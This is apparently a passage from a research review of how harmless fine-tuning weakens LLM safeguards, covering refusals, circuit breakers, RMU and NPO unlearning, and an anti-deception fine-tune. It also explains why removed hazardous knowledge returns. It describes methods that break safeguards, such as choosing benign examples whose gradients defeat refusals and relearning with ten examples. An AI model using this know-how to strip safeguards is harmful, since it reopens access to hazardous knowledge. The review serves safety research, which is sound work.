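A second study, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), also subjected several of these published models to harmless training. It tested nine models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including the circuit-breaker model, two models with latent adversarial training and a TAR model trained to refuse. One of its 11 attacks was LoRA fine-tuning on harmless text, which the paper describes as coming from WikiText. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether tampering with a model could reveal its weakness to jailbreaks that no one had tried yet, and none of the paper's four stated contributions isolates the effect of harmless training on a refusal safeguard.

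A related experiment in the same paper suggests that harmful fine-tuning is a poor substitute for harmless fine-tuning as a test. Che and colleagues used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attacked the resulting models, and grouped the attacks by which models they worked on. Harmless fine-tuning fell in the same group as jailbreak prompts that can be found without gradients, the signals used to adjust a network's weights in training. The two kinds of harmful fine-tuning stood apart from all the other attacks. These models had lost knowledge instead of gaining stronger refusals, so the pattern may not carry over to refusal safeguards. If it does, a safeguard that fails under malicious training could still hold up reasonably well under a customer's harmless data, as CRL did to a small extent.

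O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, applied circuit breaking to 6.9-billion-parameter language models that they had trained from scratch. They added LoRA matrices at six layers spread through the network, and in a second version they added latent adversarial training. Their fine-tuning tests included harmless WikiText and text about biological threats, and they found that circuit breaking quickly became ineffective. That fits with Hossain and colleagues' tests, where rerouting also did poorly. But O'Brien and colleagues were using circuit breakers to suppress biology knowledge, in models they had not trained as assistants. Those models had no trained refusals, so we can't tell from this experiment how a circuit breaker and a refusal would hold up together in a chat model.

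None of these studies appears to have repeated the jailbreaks after the harmless fine-tuning, which would be a more demanding test of what circuit breakers are for. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most plain requests, so the circuit breaker could improve its answers to them by only about 11 percentage points. The gains were much larger under attack. For example, Zou and colleagues reported that an attack that directly alters the model's activations succeeded 91.2% of the time without the circuit breaker and 8.7% with it. A fine-tuned model could lose most of that protection and still refuse plain requests, so a test that used only plain requests would miss the loss.

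There seems to be no test of whether self-other overlap, a fine-tune meant to make models less deceptive, survives later harmless training. Carauleanu and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds and tested each resulting version on 250 deception scenarios, but only immediately after the fine-tune. A test after further training would take little compute, since training all three models with all five seeds took about 65 minutes. Someone could fine-tune the five Mistral-7B versions and the original Mistral-7B on the same set of ordinary instructions, then rerun the deception scenarios on all six. The original model needs the extra training too, because harmless data might change how often it deceives even without the safeguard. Using five seeds would also show how much the result varies between training runs.

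## Does knowledge removed by unlearning return after unrelated fine-tuning?

Unlearning tries to leave a model as if it had never read certain material. Retraining without that material would do this properly, but it is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers approximate it with a short fine-tune. The forget set is the material to remove, and the retain set is the material to keep.

Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge from a model's weights, while refusal training leaves it there. If a model regains an unlearned ability after fine-tuning on text that doesn't teach it, the knowledge was still in the weights at release, and the claim that it had been removed was wrong. When fine-tuning weakens a refusal, the developer can train it again or filter the model's answers. But a developer who published the weights because they believed the knowledge was gone can't recall them.

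### RMU and NPO after ordinary fine-tuning

In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to make unlearning more durable, and first measured how quickly the effects of existing methods fade. They removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B with RMU, the random-vector method, and separately with negative preference optimisation (NPO), an output-level method that treats the hazardous text as examples of bad answers and makes it less probable.

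They then fine-tuned both models and the original on everyday tasks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and AGNews, in which the model sorts news stories into four categories. Training continued until accuracy on the new task levelled off. They measured forget quality, which is 1 minus the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, so random guessing would give 0.75.

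| Zephyr-7B version | Before fine-tuning | GSM8K | AGNews | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The fine-tuning figures are averages over three checkpoints (a quarter of the way through, halfway and at the end), so a model whose score was still falling finished with a lower score than the table shows.

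Before the later fine-tuning, RMU was 0.32 above the original model and NPO was 0.16 above it. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, their leads over an original model fine-tuned the same way were 0.04 and 0.10, so RMU kept about an eighth of its effect and NPO kept more than half. Both kept slightly more after fine-tuning on AGNews. The RMU model also learned the new tasks about as well as the original did, scoring 42.4% on GSM8K against 41.3%, so a customer who checked only its math performance would not notice that the unlearning had weakened.

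The NPO model still answered 48% of the biology questions correctly before any fine-tuning, so it had less removed knowledge to recover than the other model. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that representation-level methods in general hold up worse.

### Ten examples

An earlier experiment on the same base model comes closer to a fair comparison. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the RMU version of Zephyr-7B published by its developers and trained their own NPO version. As an example of ordinary safety training, they also used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a third version to prefer a refusal to a correct answer on hazardous questions. All three scored between 27.9% and 29.9% on the biology questions, against 64.4% for the original model. The test counts whichever of the four options the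 model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a model can't lower its score by refusing.

RMU's developers had already reported that training on the forget set reversed the unlearning. Łucki and colleagues found that training on harmless text could largely reverse it too. After LoRA fine-tuning on ten examples from WMDP's biology retain set, accuracy rose to 61.6% for the RMU model, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO. These gains restored 92%, 80% and 66% of the lost accuracy, respectively. MMLU scores fell by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered completely.

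The paper slightly overstates the case when it calls these examples unrelated to the hazardous knowledge, because the retain set excludes the hazardous material but is still biology. The examples were plain text for the RMU model and multiple-choice questions, the same format as the test, for the NPO and DPO models. The matching format should have helped the NPO and DPO models recover the knowledge, yet the RMU model recovered the most.

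So RMU was the least durable method in both comparisons, including one where the methods started out nearly equal. This result may not extend to every method that works on activations. NPO damaged the model more, lowering its MMLU score by six points while RMU lowered it by only one, and a method that changes the model more may be harder to undo for that reason alone. RMU also updates only three layers, which could be why it was less durable, rather than the fact that it targets activations.

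NPO's durability also varies. When Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, later fine-tuning lowered forget quality from 0.73 to an average of 0.61 across the six tasks, against 0.29 for the fine-tuned original, so NPO kept about 70% of its effect. They also used NPO to make a model forget BBC news articles. Unlearning cut the model's score for reproducing the text word for word from 58.4 to 2.5, but fine-tuning on WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles about what a word in a sentence refers to, brought it back to 57.3. Which method lasts longer evidently depends a good deal on the model and on what it has to forget.

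### Text on the same subject

Fine-tuning on data that shares a subject with the forgotten material, but doesn't contain it, can bring the knowledge back. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) called this benign relearning. They picked 15 WMDP questions, had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general background on their subjects, and ran a second pass to remove any answers. Then they fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on these paragraphs and asked them 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 10.

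The original model averaged 5.92. NPO lowered the score to 1, the minimum, and fine-tuning on the background paragraphs raised it to 5.08. For two simpler output-level methods, the score rose to 5.2 from 1.67 (gradient ascent) and 1.09 (gradient difference).

Some of that rise may be recovered fluency. The unlearned models often produced strings of broken punctuation, and training on any well-formed English could fix that and raise a judge's scores. But fluency can't explain the Harry Potter test. Hu and colleagues had Llama-2-7B unlearn the books, then fine-tuned it on passages from which they had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When the unlearning had been light, the model produced the missing name in more than 70% of tests. Heavier unlearning made the name harder to recover.

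Hu and colleagues could easily restore an RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy, but not its ability to complete sentences on the forgotten subjects. A model in that state can pick the right option but can't explain the subject, which makes it much less useful to someone seeking help. The protection may not last through longer training, though. Wang and colleagues print sample replies from RMU and NPO models after full fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, and both models' replies contain the forgotten content again.

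Hu and colleagues used a toy case to study what makes relearning work. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on lists of common first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" repeatedly appeared together, made it unlearn the lists, and retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". The model then produced "Mark" every time when the original data had seven repetitions of the pair, 23% of the time with three, and never with one.

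Hu and colleagues also varied the retraining text. English text ending in "Anthony" gave 100% recovery, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" gave only 9%, no better than gibberish. A list of English women's names, which resembled the forgotten lists but was related to the missing pair only in that both were names, gave 20%. They interpreted these results as an effect of relatedness, but the results fit at least as well with the idea that the form of the text matters.

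### Text in the same form

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) first re-examined evidence from a benchmark called BLUR that recovery depends on how close the new text is in topic to the removed knowledge. BLUR's on-topic datasets were often larger, so models trained on them got more weight updates. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the number of updates and compared each model's best score during training, most of the on-topic datasets' advantage disappeared. Training on lorem ipsum, the Latin placeholder text, restored knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as training on text about Harry Potter.

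Yoon and colleagues ran their main experiment on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a version of Llama-2-7b-chat that had learned the whole set, made it unlearn ten authors, and tested whether it could still give their full names. They compared two kinds of harmless retraining data. The first contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote. The second contained requests for full names, worded almost identically to the test questions, but only for authors the model was supposed to remember.

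They scored similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer string

The first set scored 0.23 against the test questions and the second 0.45. In one group of runs, fine-tuning on the data about the same authors recovered no names at any checkpoint, even though some answers in that data contained those names. Fine-tuning on the data in the same wording recovered 20% of the names after 11 steps and 80% after 23. The same pattern held for the output-level methods gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB.

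Yoon and colleagues think the knowledge returns because unlearning suppresses the wrong part of the answer. TOFU answers tend to open with a stock phrase, roughly "The full name of the author is", before giving the name. Training to make the whole answer unlikely mostly suppresses the phrase, because it recurs across answers. Later data with the same phrasing makes the phrase likely again, and the model then gives the name. To check this, they gave an unlearned model the opening phrase without any retraining, and it completed the name about 90% of the time. When they reworded the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, supplying the phrase stopped working and recovery largely disappeared.

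Phrasing can easily matter on TOFU because its questions are so uniform. TOFU also tests knowledge that the model learned in fine-tuning, whereas knowledge of hazardous biology comes from the original training run. Because of this difference, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) limits its proposed mathematical account of benign relearning to knowledge learned in fine-tuning.

Yoon and colleagues ran two tests on knowledge of the second kind. In one, Llama-2-7B unlearned the answers to ten Harry Potter trivia questions. Fine-tuning it on a passage about Harry Potter did little to restore its scores, though the passage fully or partly answered five of the questions. Fine-tuning on similar trivia about Sherlock Holmes, Star Wars and other fiction restored the scores, sometimes to above their level before unlearning. Those higher scores suggest that the model was partly just learning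 how to answer trivia questions.

The other test guards against that. Zephyr-7B unlearned WMDP's biology papers, including a harmless review of blood-pressure enzymes, and was tested on five questions about the review. One retraining set copied the review's sentences but replaced the key terms with irrelevant words such as "caravans" and "kayaks". Another copied the form of the five questions. Retraining on the altered review restored nearly all the lost knowledge after about 24 steps, while retraining on the imitation questions restored much less. Recovery therefore depended on resemblance to the text the model unlearned, though five questions about one paper are weak evidence for a general rule.

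None of this work tested RMU, and phrasing can't fully explain why RMU's effect is lost. Fine-tuning on GSM8K undid most of it, even though mathematics problems share neither subject nor form with biology papers. The experiments also differ greatly in the amount of training. A few dozen steps may need a close match in form to undo unlearning, while several passes through a whole dataset can undo it without one.

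DPO, which teaches refusals, did worse than gradient ascent and NPO in these tests, the same ordering Łucki and colleagues found. After DPO, the removed knowledge returned almost fully within a few steps of retraining on similarly worded text. Output-level methods therefore differ from one another about as much as they differ from RMU.

### Wikipedia text on eight suppressed models

Che and colleagues cover more representation-level methods than anyone else. They tested eight methods for suppressing biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including RMU, RepNoise and circuit breakers. Their harmless LoRA run used 400 passages of WikiText. This is probably a gentle test because WikiText was also the retain set, so the safeguards had already been trained with a loss meant to preserve the model's behavior on that kind of text.

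The paper's summary table reports the worst result across all the tampering tests, so accuracy after the WikiText run can't have been higher than these figures. Before suppression, the model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly, and RMU and circuit breakers each cut this to 26%. In the worst test, accuracy rose back to 57% with RMU and 66% with circuit breakers. With RepNoise it rose from 29% to 65%. With gradient difference, an output-level method, it rose from 25% to 67%, so RMU resisted tampering better here. NPO wasn't among the eight methods tested.

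Che and colleagues class their other fine-tuning runs as adversarial, but half of those runs used only non-hazardous biology papers. In one of them, a single weight update raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One update is too little to teach a model a field, so this result suggests that a company fine-tuning an unlearned model on its own harmless biology documents could restore the removed knowledge almost at once, without noticing.

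Because the WikiText run's results track those of adversarial prompts, a short harmless fine-tune could be an easy way to detect that the knowledge is still recoverable, even in a model whose weights customers will never change.

Only TAR resisted recovery, with a worst score of 36%, but again the model lost much of its ability, scoring 0.12 on MT-Bench compared with the original's 0.78. A newer method may avoid this tradeoff. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed with JensUn++ didn't return in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct under benign relearning. If that holds for larger models and for hazardous knowledge, rapid recovery is a flaw in particular methods rather than in unlearning itself.

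### Could the model have learned the material again?

In some tests, a model's score can rise because the model learns from the new training, not because hidden knowledge returns. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) shows this in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. After the networks had forgotten the digit 3, the experimenters refitted the last layer on all ten digits, including 3. One unlearned network recovered to 97.7% accuracy on 3s. But a network retrained from scratch without any 3s reached 95.3% after the same refit, so nearly all of the apparent recovery was ordinary learning.

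The fair comparison is with a model that never saw the material and gets the same later training:

excess recovery = unlearned model's score − never-exposed model's score

In the digit test, the excess is 2.4 percentage points. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies this standard to models that store facts as a network of linked entities, and its later training data contains none of the forgotten facts. It also describes earlier work on image models, in which fine-tuning on retained data alone revived the forgotten material in most unlearned models but not in retrained ones.

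Yoon and colleagues ran the control for language models. They took a Llama-2-7b-chat that had learned TOFU without the ten authors and fine-tuned it on both of their retraining sets. It produced none of the ten names at any checkpoint, so the names behind the unlearned model's 80% recovery must have come from that model's weights.

Full names suit this test because a model can't guess them, whereas the answers to other TOFU questions are easier to guess. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained without the forget set still answered a considerable share of the questions about it correctly, probably because the invented authors resemble one another. An experimenter who assumed a baseline of zero on those questions would mistake correct guesses for hidden knowledge.

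The WMDP experiments on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B had no such control, which would require training a model from scratch on filtered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for *Deep Ignorance*. Without one, the case that knowledge returned, rather than being learned again, depends on what the fine-tuning data could have taught. GSM8K contains no virology. For relearning to explain the results of Łucki and colleagues, their ten examples would have had to teach the RMU model about 400 extra correct answers. Results from the paragraphs that Hu and colleagues generated are more open to doubt, since background on a subject can help a model work out an answer that the text never states.

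Relearning is therefore a poor explanation for most of the recovery on WMDP. But a never-exposed model might well score above 25% on these questions by reasoning from general biology, and fine-tuning might help it do so. Some of the rise from 29.9% to 61.6% could come from such reasoning, and it's impossible to tell how much without the missing control.

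## Why does harmless training data interfere with a safeguard?

Training on books, news stories and arithmetic problems can weaken a model's refusals and bring back knowledge that RMU had suppressed, even though this data doesn't teach the model to answer dangerous requests. The usual explanation comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. A network uses the same weights for all its tasks. Training on a new task changes whichever weights lower the new loss, including weights that an earlier task depended on. Researchers call the resulting damage interference. Its size depends on how far the weights move and how sensitive the safeguard is to movement in that direction.

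### The safety loss around the safeguarded weights

Let θ be the weights at the end of safety training, L the safety loss, and Δ the change that later fine-tuning makes. If Δ is small,

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient, or slope, of the safety loss at θ, and H is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. If safety training has reached a minimum, the slope there is zero, so the curvature term accounts for almost all of the rise in loss.

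Suppose a model has only two weights, and the safety loss has a curvature of 100 in a sharp direction and 1 in a flat direction. An update of length 0.1 along the sharp direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The same update along the flat direction raises it by 0.005. If the update points mostly along the flat direction but has a cosine of 0.1 with the sharp one, the loss rises by about 0.01. Half of that increase comes from the sharp direction, although the update moves only 0.01 along it.

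For a model that already gives the safe answers with the right probabilities, H is the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the weights changes the output probabilities. Representation-level safeguards require a different measure because their targets are activations. RMU's forget loss is a squared distance, so near its minimum it rises fastest along the weight changes that move the activations on hazardous text the most.

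The rerouting loss used for circuit breakers doesn't fit the expansion as well, because it rises linearly as soon as the activation turns from a right angle back toward its original direction. At that corner, halving a small update halves the damage, whereas at a smooth minimum it would cut the damage to a quarter. Circuit-breaker training also balances this loss against the retain loss, so the rerouting loss may still have a nonzero gradient when training ends. For both reasons, the gradient term could matter more for circuit breakers than for a refusal-trained model at its minimum.

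### Why chance is a poor explanation

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, calculate what would happen if harmless fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction. In a model with n weights, the average rise in safety loss would be

(length of update)² / 2n × total curvature

If a model has 8 billion weights and the loss has a curvature of 100 along 1,000 directions and is flat along the rest, a random update of length 0.1 would raise the loss by about 0.00000006. That increase is too small to notice, so random updates can't explain the problems seen after harmless fine-tuning.

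A random change can still destroy a safeguard if it is large enough. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added random noise to every weight of a model. Once the noise reached a certain level, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, while its general ability was declining only slowly. So fine-tuning could do damage because its updates are large, because they point toward the sharp directions more than random changes would, or both.

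Researchers have tested these explanations on language models with output-level safety training. Applying them to circuit breakers or RMU is reasoning by analogy, except where tests of those safeguards provide evidence on the same point.

### Conflicting gradients

One training step on an example z changes the loss on every other example. To a first approximation, the loss on z′ falls by

η ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)

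where η is the learning rate. A positive dot product means that learning z also helps the model produce z′, and a negative one means that it makes z′ less likely. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this relation to rank harmless examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful answers and how little they matched those of safe ones.

After fine-tuning on the 100 top-ranked examples from Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave fully harmful answers to 66.5% of harmful requests, compared with 13.0% after training on 100 random examples. On Dolly, another set of instructions and answers, the figures were 53.3% and 8.2%. Each run took only 25 weight updates. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics, and training on random mathematics problems weakened the safeguard more than training on random general instructions.

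The comparison with safe answers was essential. When He and colleagues ranked Dolly only by similarity to harmful answers, the 100 most similar examples produced a rate of 4.9% and the 100 least similar produced 47.9%, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Conflict with refusals therefore seems to matter at least as much as resemblance to harmful answers. But the ranking doesn't show that the safety loss was steep to begin with, because He and colleagues rescaled the gradients before comparing them, so the scores reflect only the gradients' direction.

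Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found damaging examples without comparing them with harmful or safe answers. They identified outliers by the dot product of each example's gradient with itself. At first, over 90% of the examples they found had very short answers. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens weakened refusals badly, probably because refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. This training also made the model's harmful answers too short to be much use.

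Guan and colleagues scored Alpaca examples by the dot product of each example's gradient with itself, corrected for example length. Fine-tuning on 100 examples selected this way raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average harmfulness score from 1.18 to 3.47 on a scale of 1 to 5, while fine-tuning on 100 random examples left it at 1.13. The dot product is the gradient's squared magnitude, so it doesn't measure whether the gradient opposes refusals. The result is often cited as evidence of gradient conflict, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that examples with large gradients move the weights further.

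Gradient conflict can make the damage much worse, but it can't be the whole cause, since Guo and colleagues found that low-conflict examples also break refusals. Circuit breakers should be less vulnerable to the problem with short answers. Their training covers activations throughout a harmful answer, so changing the model's first few words would leave the rest of the safeguard in place. Testing for gradient conflict directly would require comparing the gradients of harmless examples with the gradient of the rerouting loss.

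### Similarity between safety data and task data

Two tasks are more likely to interfere if they use the same internal features. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety training lasts longer when its examples are unlike the customer's data. They trained Llama-2 base models to follow instructions, adding safety examples chosen for high or low similarity to a later task, and then fine-tuned the models on that task. They measured similarity as the cosine between final-layer activations.

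With 5,000 safety examples, the 7B model gave unsafe answers to 44.7% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca if the safety data was similar to Alpaca, and 39.7% if it was dissimilar. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, the corresponding rates were 39.0% and 35.7%. The largest gap was 10.3 points, for the 13B model fine-tuned on SAMSum (80.3% and 70.0%).

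Part of that largest gap probably existed before any later fine-tuning, when the 13B models averaged 16.7% with similar safety data and 10.3% with dissimilar data. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. Using all 7,774 examples instead of the 5,000 least similar ones cut the 13B model's rate after SAMSum from 70.0% to 53.3%. In one comparison, with 1,000 safety examples and Alpaca as the task, randomly chosen safety data did worse than the most similar data (56.3% against 48.3%), which a simple effect of similarity can't explain.

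Hsiung and colleagues propose that similar data passes through the same internal pathways, so updates change the weights that hold the safeguard. They tested this by tracking how fast each model became unsafe during training, but they used explicitly harmful data. After five steps, the models differed by only three percentage points.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, greater similarity to safety data went with a lower attack success rate. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate was zero after fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a set of detailed explanations, and 16.0% after fine-tuning on Dolly. ORCA was more similar than Dolly to a public safety dataset, though all the similarity scores were very low. The findings may be compatible, because overlap determines whether two tasks share weights but not whether an update helps or hurts. Training on data that resembles careful, explanatory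 refusals could reinforce the weights involved in refusals.

The evidence on unlearning is similarly mixed. Overlap could explain why Che and colleagues saw rapid recovery after training on harmless biology papers, but not why RMU lost its effect after training on grade-school mathematics.

Customer data also seems to weaken the safeguard more when its examples are similar. Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into clusters of similar examples and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless list-style questions from one cluster. The model gave unsafe answers to 56.3% of requests, compared with 40.7% after training on the examples selected by He and colleagues' activation-based ranking. Gradients from similar examples may add up instead of partly cancelling, which would make the total update larger.

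### Training paths that bend toward the safeguard

Springer and colleagues offer a theory of how fine-tuning could do damage even if its first step avoids every sensitive direction. The customer's loss has its own gradient, g_c, and its own curvature, H_c. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by about

−t·g_c + (t²/2)·H_c g_c

The first term is the direction in which the weights initially move. The second describes how their path bends, because the direction of steepest descent changes as they move. If g_c is at a right angle to the safeguard's sharp directions but H_c g_c is not, the path initially avoids those directions and then curves toward them.

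Suppose the bend has size γ along a direction in which the safety loss has curvature λ. After training for time t, the weights have moved γt²/2 in that direction, which raises the safety loss by λγ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time would multiply this increase by 16, compared with only four if the first step had already pointed partly along that direction. The theory could explain why a model seems stable for a while and then fails abruptly.

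A defence that checks only the first update, or blocks a fixed set of directions, could miss a later bend in the training path. Springer and colleagues argue that the sensitive directions also rotate during training, which would make a fixed defence even less effective. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content, whichever fine-tuning method was used, which gives some reason to doubt that the directions rotate far.

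The fourth-power law is a mathematical result under stated conditions, and Springer and colleagues didn't test it by measuring damage over time. They also couldn't measure γ, because computing it for a language model takes too much computation. If the first step overlaps slightly with the sharp directions, by an amount ε, their formal bound is informative only after t exceeds 2ε/γ and before t is large enough for higher-order terms to matter.

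Springer and colleagues found that the curvature for safe answers lies mostly in a few directions. Guo and colleagues found the same in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the sharpest direction in each weight matrix accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated ΔᵀFΔ for each resulting model, where F is an estimate of the Fisher information on safe answers. After full fine-tuning, this overlap score was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage.

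Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradient matching made both models much more harmful, but the overlap scores were similar to those for the datasets that increased harmfulness least. After LoRA fine-tuning, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. The score is also less useful as a warning than the paper suggests, because calculating Δ requires fine-tuning the model first.

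For representation-level safeguards, the predicted growth in damage would depend on the loss function. RMU uses a squared distance, so damage would show the same fourth-power growth near the minimum. The rerouting loss rises linearly from its corner, so if fine-tuning curved back toward the old activations, damage would grow with the square of time.

### Learning rate and other settings

The curvature term grows with the square of the update's length, so a customer who moves the weights half as far in the same direction does a quarter of the damage. Kim and colleagues argue that much of the reported harm from benign fine-tuning comes from poor training settings. With ordinary settings, full fine-tuning on Dolly raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate, measured by searching for refusal phrases, to 16.0%. When they tuned the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient accumulation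 steps, the rate was 4.6%. The model trained with the tuned settings had learned no less, and its MT-Bench score was higher (4.89 against 4.46).

The same approach reduced the rate from 63.5% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% in Phi-3. Both models still answered many harmful requests, so good settings don't solve the problem in every model. They also helped less against jailbreaks, lowering the Llama model's rate on the WildJailbreak test only from 57.5% to 48.9%. This result is more relevant to circuit breakers, which matter most under jailbreaks.

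Kim and colleagues also averaged the weights with their earlier values during training (an exponential moving average), which cut the rate after fine-tuning on Dolly to 2.7%. Across their runs, models whose weights had moved further tended to be less safe, and plots of the loss showed a narrower, steeper valley for harmful prompts than for ordinary ones. This is consistent with moderate weight changes destroying refusals while leaving other skills mostly intact.

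This may help explain the TamperBench results, because Hossain and colleagues searched learning rates up to fifty times Kim and colleagues' default of 0.00002. A circuit breaker might do considerably better under gentler training settings, but nobody has repeated Kim and colleagues' experiment on one.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

LoRA restricts each update to a small number of directions, which often limits the damage. In Kim and colleagues' tests on Dolly, LoRA left Llama-2-7B-Chat with an attack success rate of 3.7%, lower than even the tuned version of full fine-tuning. But the advantage isn't consistent across models, as Springer and colleagues' average harmfulness scores show on a scale from 1 to 5. The Alpaca and GSM8K sets have 100 random examples each.

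| Harmless data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Alpaca | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| GSM8K | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

LoRA almost completely protected the Llama model but barely helped the Qwen model. Two of the LoRA runs on Llama left the harmfulness score unchanged, which contradicts Springer and colleagues' statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

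Guo and colleagues found that LoRA's protection weakened as they fine-tuned on more data. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for text-to-image models, reports that LoRA usually harms safeguards less than full fine-tuning does, but that higher ranks do more damage. Safeguards that erase a concept through localised changes to the weights remained vulnerable even under LoRA. RMU's changes are also localised, affecting only three layers.

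*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that LoRA can learn a new task almost perfectly without losing an old one if the old task occupies many dimensions and the new one occupies few. The paper applies this to adding refusals to a model that already reasons well, where reasoning is the old task. In a later benign fine-tune, the safeguard is the old task. If it occupies only a few dimensions, as the curvature measurements suggest for refusals, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will survive.

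LoRA can be more dangerous than full fine-tuning. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training Qwen2.5-32B on covertly bad code made it broadly misaligned with LoRA, but full fine-tuning had almost no such effect. The data was designed to cause misalignment, so the result is a reason not to assume LoRA is safe in general, but it isn't evidence about ordinary customers' fine-tuning.

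The direct evidence on representation-level safeguards is no more reassuring. The ten-example fine-tune with which Łucki and colleagues largely reversed RMU also used LoRA.

### Supervised training compared with reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers from a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers call answers from the current model on-policy data.

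In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured how much its performance dropped on other tasks, including two safety tests. Reinforcement learning caused little forgetting, while supervised fine-tuning caused much more for a similar gain on the new task. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in the supervised models, but they then improved less on the new task.

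Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting because it trains the model on its own current answers. Removing the penalty that keeps a model close to its original outputs made little difference in most of the reinforcement-learning runs. Supervised training on answers collected once from the original model still caused forgetting, but collecting fresh answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. A company could therefore get some of the benefit without switching to reinforcement learning.

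Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that much of the forgetting can be predicted from the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions with a small divergence, but training the image classifier on a supervised dataset built to have the smallest possible divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

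They also found that the size of the weight change did not reliably predict forgetting across training methods. Kim and colleagues did link the size of the change to lost safety, but they compared runs with similar training. Both results are consistent with the loss expansion, because size predicts damage well only when the updates point in roughly the same direction.

It is less clear that a small KL divergence would protect a safeguard. Shenfeld and colleagues tested skills such as coding and general knowledge, not refusals, and Chen and colleagues' main comparison averages safety with other abilities. The divergence is also measured only on prompts from the new task. A circuit breaker acts on harmful text, which a mathematics dataset doesn't contain, so training could leave the model's answers to mathematics problems almost unchanged while shifting its activations on harmful requests.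 Researchers could test this by training the same circuit-broken model to the same mathematics score with each method, then comparing its activations and answers on harmful prompts.

### Repeated fine-tuning

A model may go through several rounds of harmless training, for example by its developer, a software company, and one of that company's customers. Suppose each of ten rounds moves the weights by 0.01 along the sharp direction from the earlier example, where the curvature is 100. The first round raises the safety loss by 0.005. If all ten rounds move the weights the same way, the total movement is 0.1 and the loss rises by 0.5, a hundred times as much. If each round is equally likely to move the weights forward or back, the average rise is 0.05.

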